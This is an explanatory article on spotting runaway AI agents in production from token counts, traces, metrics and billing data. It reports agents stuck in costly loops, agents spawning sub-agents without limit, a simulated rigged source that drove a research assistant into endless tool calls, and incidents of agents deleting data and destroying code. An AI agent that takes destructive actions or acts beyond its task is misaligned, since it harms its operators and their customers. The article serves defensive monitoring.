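# Detecting runaway AI agents in production from usage trends

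## AI agents in production and the usage data they leave

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools until it judges the task finished. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a web search or a function that issues refunds. Companies run agents in production, meaning on real work for real users, to answer customers, write code or process documents. The organisation that runs an agent, called its operator, pays for the text the model reads and writes, so it records how much the agent uses each hour. In most set-ups, the records also show what each run of the agent did.

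Those counts exist mainly for billing, but operators can also monitor them around the clock. An agent that goes wrong often keeps working, whether by repeating a failing query, multiplying its own work or drifting into work nobody asked for. Such runaway activity continues to consume resources or take actions beyond what the task requires, and nothing in the agent's own process stops it. To work out what operators can learn about such an agent from usage totals, we first need to know where the totals come from.

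### One session, step by step

A session is one run of an agent on one task, from start to stop. For example, a customer writes to an online shop's support agent that the shop charged her twice for one order. The shop, the agent and all the agent's figures are fictional.

1. The shop's program sends the model the agent's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. This is the first model call. The model returns a request to look up her orders. The record of this step holds the model's name, the amount of text in and out, and the reason the model stopped, in this case a tool request.
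2. The shop's program runs the lookup. This is a tool call: one request by the agent to an outside program. Its record holds the tool's name, the time it took and any error.
3. The program adds the request and the result to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model. This second model call leaves the same kind of record as the first, with a larger input.
4. The loop goes round until the model returns an answer with no tool request in it. The session then ends and leaves a summary with its total usage, its cost, the number of rounds and a session identifier.

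Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *How tool use works* that the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the tool and returns the result. Each of these tool calls has its own identifier, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, so the program can match each result to its call. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. With these, a single request from the operator may trigger several searches before a response comes back, so operators who count only the requests they send will undercount actions.

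The records of one session, arranged in order, make up its trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has a draft format for agents. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace in this format as a tree, with one entry for the whole run and, below it, an entry for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an optional conversation identifier that links the entries from one session.

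By default, these traces record model names, token counts and durations. The operator has to turn on the recording of messages and tool arguments, which may contain private data. The default trace of the double charge would show that the agent looked something up and how long it took, but not whose order it was or what the agent told the customer.

The closing summary is least dependable for the sessions where an operator would most want it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the guide to a software kit for building agents, lists no limit on rounds or spending unless the operator sets one. The summary arrives only when the loop ends, so a session that never finishes doesn't produce one. After a crash, the cost fields may read zero. The main usage field also leaves out subagents, the helper agents that an agent can start for parts of its task, so the operator has to read a different field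 to include them. Adding up the records of individual steps is safer than relying on the summary.

### What a session costs in tokens

Providers measure and bill model use in tokens, units of text that are typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. They charge different prices for input tokens, which go into the model, and output tokens, which come out. They charge much less for input that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. The bill and the token count can therefore change by different proportions, which matters when choosing which one to track.

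The total for a session is a plain sum, and *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a study of agents that direct drones, counts it that way. If a session has n model calls, and call k takes in a<sub>k</sub> tokens and puts out b<sub>k</sub>, the total is:

$$S = (a_1 + b_1) + (a_2 + b_2) + \dots + (a_n + b_n)$$

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* points out that a tool uses no tokens while it runs. However, its result is added to the conversation, which makes every later input longer.

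That last effect makes token use grow faster than the number of calls. Suppose the support agent's first call takes 2,300 tokens and each later call takes 600 more than the one before. Ten calls then take 10 × 2,300 + 600 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 50,000 tokens, and twenty calls take 160,000, more than three times as many. *TokenCast* (2026), which tries to forecast agents' token consumption while they work, identifies this dependence between steps as a main reason forecasting is hard.

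The growth has a limit because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the conversation nears that limit, Anthropic's kit summarises the older part. The growth can also be uneven. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed one coding session round by round and found that the cost of rereading old context rose gradually, while the spikes came from rounds that added new material, such as a file or test output.

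The support agent's figures ignore the growth and use the average for every call, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A session has 10 model calls of 5,000 tokens each, for a total of 50,000 tokens.

The support agent uses fairly few tokens. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) models a typical session as three user messages with eight tool calls each, and the 1,465 tool results it collected from production averaged 14,319 tokens. One result of that size would contain more tokens than two of the support agent's model calls combined. The paper's model assumes that the software passes on a short digest of large results, which lowers the average to 2,909 tokens. Coding agents use even more tokens. In tests by Bai and colleagues, two of the eight models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than a third model. The example is still useful for the proportions between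 its numbers, but 50,000 tokens should not be taken as a norm.

### From sessions to a usage series

A usage series is a usage measure recorded at regular intervals, such as tokens per hour. The support agent handles 2,000 sessions on a weekday and 400 on a weekend day, and its traffic follows the customers' waking hours.

| Period | Sessions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A weekday | 2,000 | 100 million |
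| A weekend day | 400 | 20 million |
| One of the busiest hours | 200 | 10 million |
| The hour from 02:00 | 5 | 0.25 million |

Operators can often get such a series without building anything. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes a service that returns an organisation's token totals by the minute, hour or day, usually within five minutes of a request's completion. Operators can split the totals by model, workspace or API key (the credential that a program uses to reach the model), among other things, but not by session. The service reports dollar costs only by the day, so an operator who relies on it alone would see Tuesday night's loop in the token totals within minutes, but in the dollar figures only as part of Tuesday's total.

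The series and the trace come from the same events. In one of its busiest hours, the support agent makes 2,000 model calls, and each leaves a record with a token count. Adding up the counts gives one point in the series, 10 million tokens. Grouping the same records by session, in order, gives 200 traces. How many tokens each session used, and in what order, can't be recovered from the sum. A trace keeps those details but doesn't show whether the hour as a whole was unusual.

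It makes sense to look at the sums first, mostly because the traces, though they hold more, take too long to read. At two minutes a trace, a weekday's 2,000 sessions would take about 67 hours, more than eight people could read in an eight-hour day. The same weekday as an hourly series is 24 numbers on one chart. A team writing on the site of CNCF, the foundation that looks after the monitoring system Prometheus and other open-source projects, reached the same conclusion after some months of running agents, with only hundreds of sessions a day. Its rule is to use metrics (its word for numerical series like these) for alerts, and traces to find out what went wrong.

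The design of monitoring tools is also a reason to chart totals rather than individual sessions. Prometheus keeps a separate series for every distinct combination of labels. Labels such as agent name or tool name are safe because they have few distinct values. A session identifier would create a new series for every session, and the Prometheus team warns that thousands of new series a day will crash the server. Details about individual sessions therefore go into the trace store, and the dashboard shows totals.

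The argument from reading time applies less to software than to people, though. The same team automatically checks every finished trace for length, cost, number of tool calls and signs of looping, and people read only the sessions the check flags. This gives an operator a view of individual sessions, which hourly totals cannot provide. The operator still needs some idea of what a normal session looks like, and a check on finished traces cannot flag a session while it is still running.

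### Baselines and alerts

An operator judges a usage total by comparing it with a baseline, the range of values expected for that series at that time. For the support agent, the baseline is around 10 million tokens in a busy hour and around 0.25 million in the hour from 02:00, so a total of 5 million would be low in the busy hour but 20 times the expected level at night. Monitoring software sends an alert when a value breaks a rule, for example when an hourly total leaves its baseline. Rules can also apply to single sessions, and the CNCF team recommends an alert when one session costs more than some multiple of that agent's recent average.

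The baseline has to be a range because an agent's token use varies between runs, even on the same task. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 coding problems four times each. On average, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in the most extreme case it used 30 times as many. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a much smaller spread, a factor of 1.34, from rerunning an identical coding task. These figures come from different set-ups, neither of them in customer support, so an operator would do better to measure its own agent's spread than to rely on either. With either spread, a support session of 70,000 tokens is not evidence of a problem.

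Suppose one session goes wrong and uses 500,000 tokens, ten times the average. If it replaces a normal session in a busy hour, the hourly total rises from 10 million to 10.45 million, or 4.5%. A handful of extra customers would have the same effect. The same session in the hour from 02:00 raises the total from 0.25 million to 0.7 million, nearly three times the usual value.

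## What runaway activity is and how it starts

Activity is runaway only if the agent does more than the task needs and nothing in its own process would stop the excess. A night-time total nearly three times the usual value shows that usage rose, but not that the agent has run away.

The second condition excludes ordinary waste. A support agent that looks up the same order three times and then answers the customer has wasted some tokens, but it stopped by itself. Often an agent stops only because the model judges that the task is finished. If the model never makes that judgement, the loop runs until a person or a limit set by the operator ends it.

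### Other causes of the same curve

Suppose the support agent uses 5 million tokens between 02:00 and 03:00, 20 times the expected 0.25 million. A session stuck in a loop could cause this by making 950 extra calls of 5,000 tokens each. Four causes other than runaway activity could produce the same total.

Recorded usage can jump for other reasons. Someone may have requested the work. If the shop's staff had asked the agent to go through 95 old complaints overnight, at 50,000 tokens each, the hour's total would also come to 5 million. Demand may have risen, perhaps because the payment system failed and 95 extra customers wrote in. The meter may be wrong, for example because it recorded the same calls several times. Or an outsider may be using the shop's API key, in which case the agent may be working normally.

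Theft of AI access can look much like a runaway agent. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes an accounting agent that got into a loop and disrupted live business transactions. The case comes from Google's security firm Mandiant. It is not in the 9 March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026); Help Net Security was reporting on a later edition. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) covers a separate investigation by Google and Mandiant, in which a criminal used a company's stolen keys to supply a service that resells access to AI models.

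| | Accounting agent in a loop | Criminal with stolen keys |
|---|---|---|
| Model or other API calls | over 15,000 | over 500,000 |
| Time | under 1 hour | under 8 hours |
| Cost | about $50,000 | nearly $1 million |
| Calls per second | about 4 | about 17 |
| Cost per call | about $3.30 | about $2 |

A runaway agent and a thief calling the model directly would both appear as a sudden, steep climb on a chart of hourly spending. They need different remedies, because stopping the agent does not stop the thief. Since the thief's calls bypass the agent, they appear in the provider's bill but leave no traces in the operator's own records.

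Small companies can suffer the same kind of theft. A software firm that usually paid Google $180 a month for its Gemini models incurred $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. That is about 457 times its normal monthly bill and nearly 7,000 times its usual rate of spending. The account is based on a Reddit post by one of the firm's three developers. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* dates the theft to 11 and 12 February and notes conflicting claims about whether the developers had exposed the key themselves. Google's representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

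Theft doesn't always produce such an obvious spike. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lost $600,000 worth of credits to someone with a stolen key, and nobody realised for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*).

Security guidance often groups these causes together. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, has a category called "unbounded consumption" for applications that lack proper controls on resource use. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that the category rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in 2026. It covers runaway agents, stolen keys, prompts designed to make a model think at great length, and rivals who send huge numbers of queries to copy a model. This grouping makes sense when deciding which limits to set, because a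 spending cap helps against all of them, but it is less useful when deciding what to switch off during a spike.

### A good answer at 40 times the price

Suppose a research agent usually spends $2 on a question, but on one question it spends $80 and returns a good answer. The agent may still have run away, because we can't tell from the quality of the answer whether either condition holds.

By the definition, the session was expensive but not runaway, because the agent ended it itself. The question may have been hard enough to need every source the agent read. Or the agent may have had its answer after $10 and spent the other $70 rereading the same pages. The operator would want to fix that, but it would not make the session runaway.

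Now suppose instead that a spending limit stopped the agent at $80, and the program then prompted the model to answer from whatever it had collected. The answer could be word for word the same, but this agent would have kept going without the limit. If it spent the last $70 rereading, it was a runaway, even though its answer was good.

This makes the definition harder to use than it looks. At $40, both versions of the session look identical, so an operator watching live has to guess whether the agent will stop. The other condition is also somewhat vague, because what a task calls for depends on the person who set it. Someone might gladly pay $80 to settle a legal question but object to paying that much for a restaurant recommendation. If nobody stated a budget, there may be no exact point at which the spending became excessive.

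### Retries and repeated calls

A runaway loop can start with a single timeout. The agent sends a request, gets no reply in the allowed time, and sends the request again. But a timeout only means that the agent stopped waiting, so the program at the other end may have finished the job and charged for it. In that case, every retry repeats both the work and the charge. Conventional software usually has a fixed number of retries, but an agent can decide each time whether to try again, and another attempt can seem reasonable as long as it lacks the result.

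*The $1.6 Million Weekend*, a March 2026 SD Times article by Derric Gilling, estimates what runaway activity might cost. In its example, a company runs a service that agents can call to review contracts for $1.58 each. On a Friday evening, one agent hits a timeout and begins retrying. By Monday morning, the service has processed the same document a thousand times, at a cost of $1,580. If the same happens with every contract in a batch of a thousand, the bill is $1.58 million. Every request is valid and stays within the rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a client may use in a given time and, as Gilling points out, measure throughput rather than waste.

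The weekend story is almost certainly an illustration. Gilling names no company, gives no source for the bill, and tells the reader to multiply to get the total. apidays' *Community Spotlight*, a trade newsletter, calls it an example, but Zuplo's *API Cost Protection* presents it as a real incident from early 2026, on a page that advertises Zuplo's rate limiting. Zuplo's opening summary also omits the batch of contracts and describes a single agent retrying a $1.58 call over a thousand times, which would not add up to the $1.6 million it reports.

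The mechanism is still plausible, and some rate limits would miss it. Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours, so a thousand retries of one document over that period is one every three or four minutes, which hardly any rate limit would block. A thousand documents retried at that rate would produce a million requests, or between four and five a second. A limit on the company's total traffic might catch that, but a limit on each session wouldn't if each session handled one document.

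An agent can also get stuck repeating a call that works. Say a customer mistypes her order number. The support agent looks it up, gets an empty result, and looks up the same number again. The lookup ran correctly, so there is no error to count. Many companies screen requests with a gateway, a program that checks each request before passing it on to their services, but SD Times points out that most gateways check each request in isolation. Request 847 passes even if it is a near copy of request 846. Gilling's example of a pattern worth acting on is an agent that has sent 127 identical requests and spent $200 at $3.21 a minute. That is about two requests a minute for an hour, slow enough that a person could have typed them.

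The accounting agent in Mandiant's case was much faster. Help Net Security describes the incident only as a runaway execution loop and doesn't say what caused it. An agent that waits for the model's response before each new step would struggle to make more than four calls a second. It seems more likely that this one made many calls in parallel, or that most of its calls went to a service other than a model.

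### What a growing conversation costs

Because every model call resends the whole conversation, the cost of a long loop follows a simple formula. Suppose each turn, meaning each model call, adds k tokens to the conversation. The first turn sends k input tokens, the second sends 2k, and turn n sends nk. The total for n turns is:

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = k \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The fraction comes from pairing the first turn with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Each pair adds up to (n + 1)k, and there are n/2 pairs.

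A conversation of 100 turns, each adding 2,000 tokens, uses 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million input tokens in total. The finished conversation is 200,000 tokens long, so the program has sent each token about 50 times on average. Doubling the number of turns to 200 roughly quadruples the total, to 40.2 million.

The support agent's first call uses 2,300 tokens, and each later call uses 600 more than the one before. If the agent got stuck for 100 calls, it would use 100 × 2,300 + 600 × 4,950 = 3.2 million tokens, as much as 64 normal sessions. An estimate based on the flat average of 5,000 tokens per call would be 500,000, less than a sixth of that.

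Context grows in long, useful sessions just as it does in runaway ones, so an operator who sees a rising curve can conclude only that the session is long. Growth doesn't make an agent run away, but it does mean that stopping a loop after 50 turns instead of 100 saves about three quarters of the tokens.

The formula also leaves out the model's limit on text. Once the conversation reaches that limit and the program starts summarising, the total still rises steeply, but in something closer to a straight line. Summarising could also prolong a loop, because the agent may well retry a failed query if the summary doesn't mention the failure.

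In an OWASP example quoted by SC Media, the cost per turn rises from roughly $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100, a 500-fold increase. If every turn added the same amount of text, the increase would be 100-fold, so the example must have a very short first turn or later turns that add more text. If the cost climbed evenly between those two values, the whole session would cost about $25. OWASP worries about many such sessions running at once, with each request staying within its limit while the total bill reaches hundreds of dollars.

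### Agents that multiply their own work

A single loop can do only so much in an hour, because each step has to wait for the last. An agent that hands work to other agents doesn't have this limit. Suppose an agent splits its task among three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and this continues for five levels. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents. If each uses as many tokens as a normal support session, together they use 18.2 million, nearly a fifth of the shop's weekday total. One more level would bring the number of agents to 1,093. The fault is the lack of a limit on the number of levels, since every sub-agent may be doing exactly what its parent asked and may stop when it finishes.

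Tool calls can branch in the same way. The security company Forcepoint simulated an attack on a research assistant that reads a source, finds related topics in it and looks those up too. The attacker had rigged the source to always return more topics. SC Media reports that an assistant with no limits made 500 tool calls for a simulated $10, while one with limits on calls and depth made a single call for $0.02. The simulation shows that an unlimited agent will keep following the topics, but not what this would cost a real company, because Forcepoint chose both the simulation's cap of 500 calls and the price of $0.02 per call. Forcepoint says it has not yet seen this attack in a real system.

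An agent misled like this still counts as a runaway because its own process keeps making the calls. Stopping the agent therefore stops the spending, which it wouldn't do if an attacker were using a stolen key. This kind of branching can also happen without an attacker. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Forcepoint warns that one simple request can lead to hundreds of operations, and that a badly configured automation is enough to let costs get out of control.

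An agent can also trigger itself through its own output. Suppose the support agent answers by email, and one customer has an automatic out-of-office reply. The agent's answer triggers the reply, which arrives as a new message. The shop's program starts a new session to answer it, and that answer triggers another reply. At two minutes a round, this loop adds 30 sessions and 1.5 million tokens an hour. In the hour from 02:00, that would raise the total to seven times its expected value.

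Every session in that exchange uses a normal number of calls and tokens and ends with a proper answer, so a check on individual sessions would pass them all. But nothing in the setup of agent and mailbox ends the exchange, so the definition has to cover an agent's activity as a whole and not just a single session. The exchange stays at a steady 30 sessions an hour only because each answer triggers one new message. If each answer went to two addresses with automatic replies, the number of sessions would double every round, and after ten rounds there would be more than a thousand at once.

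### How often agents run away

The available evidence consists of company surveys and counts of public incidents. Neither shows how many sessions in every thousand run away, which an operator would ideally know.

Between 27 August and 5 September, Cognizant (2026) surveyed 250 leaders in FinOps, the management of cloud and software spending, at companies in the United States, Britain and India with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these leaders, 97% reported that an agent session at their organisation had escalated beyond its expected cost or activity, and 36% reported one that had materially affected budget or operations. Only 32% reported having safeguards that automatically stop an agent stuck repeating itself. Cognizant, a consultancy, ends its article on the survey by promoting its own product for controlling AI costs.

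Even if the 97% figure is accurate, it's less alarming than it looks, because it counts organisations that have had at least one such session, and organisations run a lot of sessions. The support agent handles 10,800 a week, or about 560,000 a year. If only one session in 100,000 escalated, the shop could expect five or six a year, and its chance of having at least one would be over 99%. So nearly every company could truthfully say yes even if the problem were very rare. The question also covers more than runaway activity, because a session can exceed its expected cost and still be worth it, as with the research agent's $80 answer.

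The 36% figure is more informative because it counts only cases with real consequences, though respondents presumably decided for themselves what was material. With a random sample of 250, chance could move the figure by about six percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the sample may not resemble companies in general, because Cognizant recruited by email invitation, reports no response rate and included only people with a clear view of their company's AI spending.

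*AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026) reports an almost identical headline figure. In its survey of more than 800 decision-makers in nine countries, 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident related to agents. Rubrik, which sells data security and recovery software, supported the research. The result doesn't confirm Cognizant's, because a disruptive incident, such as a deleted file or a leaked record, could use hardly any tokens.

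In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for the data security company Cyera. They verified 344 as relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved. Most of this harm had little to do with runaway spending. The largest group of damaging incidents involved deleted data and destroyed code. Runaway bills and endless loops fall mainly under financial harm, which also includes trading agents that lost money, though some loops are counted as service disruptions.

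Halamish and Tokarev give inconsistent counts of financial cases, with 19 in their text and 10 in their chart. They used a language model to clean and group the records before people reviewed them, and they acknowledge that their collection favours incidents dramatic enough for someone to report. A loop that wasted $400 over a weekend would probably never be included. A share such as "19 out of 188" therefore describes the incidents that become public, and is weak evidence of what usually goes wrong inside companies.

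The count changes greatly depending on what is included. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list by Manifold Security, another company in the field, of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026 the list had 59 entries, covering July 2025 to September 2026. Only 24% fully disclosed the root cause, so for most of the list an outsider can't be sure whether the trouble began with a loop, a bad instruction or something else.

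## Which usage measures reveal a runaway agent

An agent's total token use is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{total tokens} = \text{sessions} \times \text{calls per session} \times \text{tokens per call}$$

For the support agent on a weekday, that is 2,000 × 10 × 5,000 = 100 million. The last two factors are averages, so the equation holds for any agent over any period. The equation is useful because different causes of a spike change different factors, and the total alone doesn't show which factor changed.

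Take the hour from 02:00 in which the support agent uses 5 million tokens instead of the expected 0.25 million. The agent's own records would look different depending on the cause:

| What happened | Sessions | Calls per session | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 5 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 95 extra customers wrote in | 100 | 10 | 5,000 |
| One session got into a loop | 5 | 33 | 31,000 |
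| A tool began returning whole documents | 5 | 10 | 100,000 |
| The meter recorded every call 20 times | 5 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Someone else used the shop's API key | 5 | 10 | 5,000 |

Ordinary growth in demand changes only the number of sessions. A loop raises both the calls per session and the tokens per call, because the stuck session makes more calls and each call resends a longer conversation. In this example, the stuck session made 123 calls, each 600 tokens larger than the one before. A software change, such as longer standing instructions, may raise only the tokens per call, but it does so in every session at once.

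The provider gives each model response its own identifier, so the operator can check for duplicate identifiers to rule out a faulty meter. If a key has been stolen, only the provider's total is 20 times too high.

Some runaway activity, such as the exchange with the out-of-office reply, increases the number of sessions, as growth does. The operator would have to count sessions per customer to notice that one customer had started 30 in an hour. Depending on how the operator records sub-agents, the 364 agents in the earlier example could appear as 364 normal sessions or as one session with 3,640 calls. Counting them under the session that started them makes the branching much easier to see.

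Toruk (2026), in *BekchiAI*, provides real figures to try this on. He gave four models the same 2,057 test tasks and recorded their calls and tokens. Dividing his totals gives the following:

| Model | Calls per task | Tokens per call | Total tokens | Input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.4 | 840 | 5.8 million | 2.0 |
| gemma-4-31B | 3.8 | 1,310 | 10.1 million | 4.6 |
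| gemma4:26b | 3.5 | 750 | 5.4 million | 5.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.5 | 1,230 | 8.8 million | 2.9 |

An operator who switched from gemma4:26b to gemma-4-31B would see total token usage nearly double with no change in demand. Calls per task would rise by only 6%, so almost all of the increase would come from more tokens per call. That pattern suggests a change of model or prompt more than a loop. The tasks were short, though, and the gap between two models could be quite different on longer ones.

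### One session among 2,000

Averages can hide a single bad session. If the session with 123 calls had happened in a busy hour with 199 normal sessions, the average would have risen only from 10 calls per session to 10.6.

The total has the same problem. Suppose the support agent has one extra session that uses 5 million tokens, 100 times the average. How visible this is depends on where the operator looks:

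| Measure | Usual value | With the extra session | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's weekday total | 100 million | 105 million | 1.05 |
| The agent's total in a busy hour | 10 million | 15 million | 1.5 |
| The agent's total in the hour from 02:00 | 0.25 million | 5.25 million | 21 |
| Tokens in one session | 50,000 | 5 million | 100 |

A 5% rise in the weekday total is easy to miss. If that total has a standard deviation of 8% (roughly, the typical distance of a day from the average), the rise is only 0.6 standard deviations, and about one ordinary weekday in four would be at least that high by chance. The rise is even harder to notice in a total that combines several agents. If the shop ran ten agents of this size, the session would add only 0.5% to the fleet's total.

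The session's own total is the best measure for a loop, because it doesn't depend on how busy the agent is. It also gives an earlier warning than an hourly total, which isn't complete until the hour is over. With growing context and 30 seconds a call, a session passes ten times the average after 38 calls, or 19 minutes. It reaches 5 million tokens, ten times as many, after about 126 calls, or about an hour.

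Operators still need the other levels. Hourly totals for each agent can reveal trouble spread over many normal sessions, especially at night. In a busy hour, the 30 sessions of the out-of-office exchange add only 15% to the agent's total, so operators also need the count per customer. Totals for each API key can reveal usage that bypasses the agent. This works best if every agent has its own key, because the operator can then compare the provider's count with the agent's records. The fleet total is mainly useful for budgeting.

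Shorter intervals make fast loops easier to detect, but they are less reliable when traffic is low. A loop that used 5 million tokens in ten minutes of a busy hour would raise token use in each of those minutes to four times its usual level. At 02:00, when the agent averages fewer than one call a minute, per-minute totals would vary widely even if nothing was wrong.

### Measures other than volume

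The operator can catch some loops before they use many tokens by looking for identical consecutive tool calls. For example, this check can catch the support agent the second time it looks up the same mistyped order number. The default trace leaves out tool arguments, but the agent's program can store a fingerprint of them, a short code that is the same whenever the arguments are the same. The check misses an agent that alternates between two calls or changes a word each time. It can also flag an agent that is properly checking every minute whether a long job has finished.

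The share of calls that fail rises when an agent keeps retrying after errors. Splitting this share by tool and by agent helps identify the cause, because model calls that fail for every agent at once suggest a problem with the provider. CNCF's contributors watch the model error rate for that reason. The failure rate would miss the case of the mistyped order number, which produces no errors.

The ratio of input to output tokens tends to rise when an agent loops, because the agent resends a long conversation to produce a short request. If each of the support agent's calls produces 200 tokens, a normal session has 24 input tokens for every output token, and the session of 126 calls has 198. A long, useful session would also have a high ratio, while an agent stuck writing endless text would have a low one. Ratios in Toruk's tests ranged from 2.0 to 5.6 on the same tasks, so an operator should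 compare an agent only with its own history on the same model.

Session duration can expose a loop that is too slow to use many tokens, such as one retry every few minutes over a weekend. The operator needs the age of sessions that are still open, because an average over finished sessions leaves out an agent that never finishes. An old session doesn't always mean a runaway agent, since the agent may be waiting for a person to approve an action. The CNCF team tracks approval delays separately to find these blocked agents.

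The number of live sub-agents can give the earliest sign of branching. If each agent starts three others once, the count goes from 1 to 4 to 13 to 40, and an operator who expects at most five could react at 13, when each sub-agent might have used hardly any tokens. The count does not reveal a single agent stuck in a loop.

Cost per completed task is the measure closest to what the operator cares about. If demand doubles, cost and completed tasks both double and the ratio stays the same, but a loop raises the ratio because it adds cost without completing anything. Dividing by correct answers changed the ranking in Toruk's tests, where gemma-4-31B used the most tokens in total but gpt-oss-120b used the most per correct answer, about 6,000 against 5,700, because it got fewer tasks right. A live support agent has no answer key, so the shop has to decide what counts as completed. If any reply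 counts, the out-of-office exchange would be recorded as 30 completed tasks an hour. Averaging over a day also dilutes the effect of a single session, so the session of 5 million tokens would raise the support agent's weekday figure by only 5%.

### What OpenTelemetry's metrics record

OpenTelemetry's draft *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* gives these measures common names and units. It defines token usage as a histogram, which counts the calls in each of several size ranges and keeps the overall sum. Software must label each entry with the operation, the provider and whether the tokens are input or output. It adds the model if known. If a provider reports both used and billable tokens, the software must record the billable ones.

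The conventions also cover the duration of model calls and several measures of response speed. A list from Dynatrace, a monitoring company, includes newer metrics for the duration of workflows, agent runs and tool calls. These are histograms too, so they record how many of each occurred. An operator can therefore estimate all three factors of total usage, using agent runs in place of sessions.

The token metric has no standard label for the agent or the session. The metrics for agent runs and tool calls can include the agent's name, but they don't count tokens. One workaround is to run each agent as a separate service, since monitoring tools can usually split metrics by service. Another is to add up the tokens from the traces, which can record the agent's name.

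Even without those labels, the histogram can reveal a loop. Its recommended size ranges include boundaries at 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 tokens. The largest call in a normal support session is the tenth, at 7,700 tokens. In a looping session, the 25th call is the first to exceed 16,384 tokens, and by then the session has used about 240,000 tokens in total. Even one call above that boundary would be unusual for this agent, however busy the hour. A large document from a tool could also push a call over it, so the operator would still need to look at the trace.

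OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* links to a separate repository for them, and Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), on the site of the software company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. On 21 August the conventions were still labelled "Development" in that repository, which had no official release. OpenTelemetry says existing software should keep using its older version of the conventions by default, so two programs in the same company could record the same measure under different names.

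An agent can appear inactive when its usage metric is missing. In Dynatrace, if the token metric stops arriving, the cost charts show $0 without any error. An alert for missing data is therefore as necessary as one for high values.

### Why session identifiers stay out of metrics

Adding the session identifier to the token metric would supply the missing label, but it risks the Prometheus crash mentioned earlier and costs money because, as Grafana Labs' *Use bounded labels* points out, customers pay for every new series. Engineers call this a problem of cardinality, the number of distinct values a label can take.

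In Prometheus's classic format, a token histogram with the 14 recommended boundaries takes 17 series: 15 for the size ranges, one for the sum and one for the count. Tracking input and output tokens separately doubles that to 34 series per model. If the session identifier were also a label, the support agent would create 34 new series per session, or 68,000 every weekday, and each would stop being useful within minutes.

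Traces can carry the identifier without this problem, and Honeycomb, another monitoring company, requires it on every entry. For live monitoring, the agent's program can keep a running total for each session and publish only the largest as a metric. This metric takes one series for any number of sessions and would climb to 5 million during the loop. The operator can then find the session in the trace store.

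### What full logging costs

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive. They use the example of a bank whose agents check new customers, but give no storage price. Storage alone wouldn't be a problem for the support agent. Its calls involve 100 million tokens a weekday, or about 400 megabytes of text at four characters a token, much of it repeated conversation. The argument is stronger for large fleets and for the cost of analysing the logs.

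Surveys suggest that companies worry about monitoring costs. In Elastic's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026 Report*, 67% of more than 500 IT decision-makers had faced unexpected costs from monitoring tools. TechRadar's *Could AI agents be causing surprise bills at your business?* covers a Splunk survey in which 57% of respondents worried that monitoring data cost them more than the systems being monitored. Elastic and Splunk both sell monitoring software, and neither result is specific to agents.

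Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating on high-risk agents and point to sampling, as used by network engineers who record, for example, one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works for estimating totals but is a poor way to find one runaway session. Keeping one session in a thousand would save two of the support agent's 2,000 weekday traces, with a 99.9% chance of discarding the runaway session.

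Anthropic's AI filters, which checked model output for policy violations, initially added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on suspicious cases. Token counts can serve as the light check for runaway agents, because they are small enough to store for every session. The operator can then use the counts to identify ordinary sessions and discard their full traces.

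### How late the bill arrives

Billing data arrive too late to stop a fast runaway. The budget tool in AWS, Amazon's cloud service, updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns customers that they may pass their budget threshold before they are notified. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case spent about $50,000 in under an hour, so at that rate an eight-hour wait would cost at least $400,000.

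More detailed cost data don't solve this. AWS customers can get hourly figures for the past 14 days, but these take up to 48 hours to appear after they opt in. AWS refreshes its general cost data at least once a day, according to *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data*.

Google Cloud's costs typically appear within a day but sometimes take longer, according to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Are there any APIs to get billing costs?*. Harness' *GCP Billing Delay* (2026) records a much longer delay, caused by a problem with Google's billing exports that Google took from 14 to 18 January to resolve. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* notes that all costs for Microsoft's cloud are estimates until the invoice.

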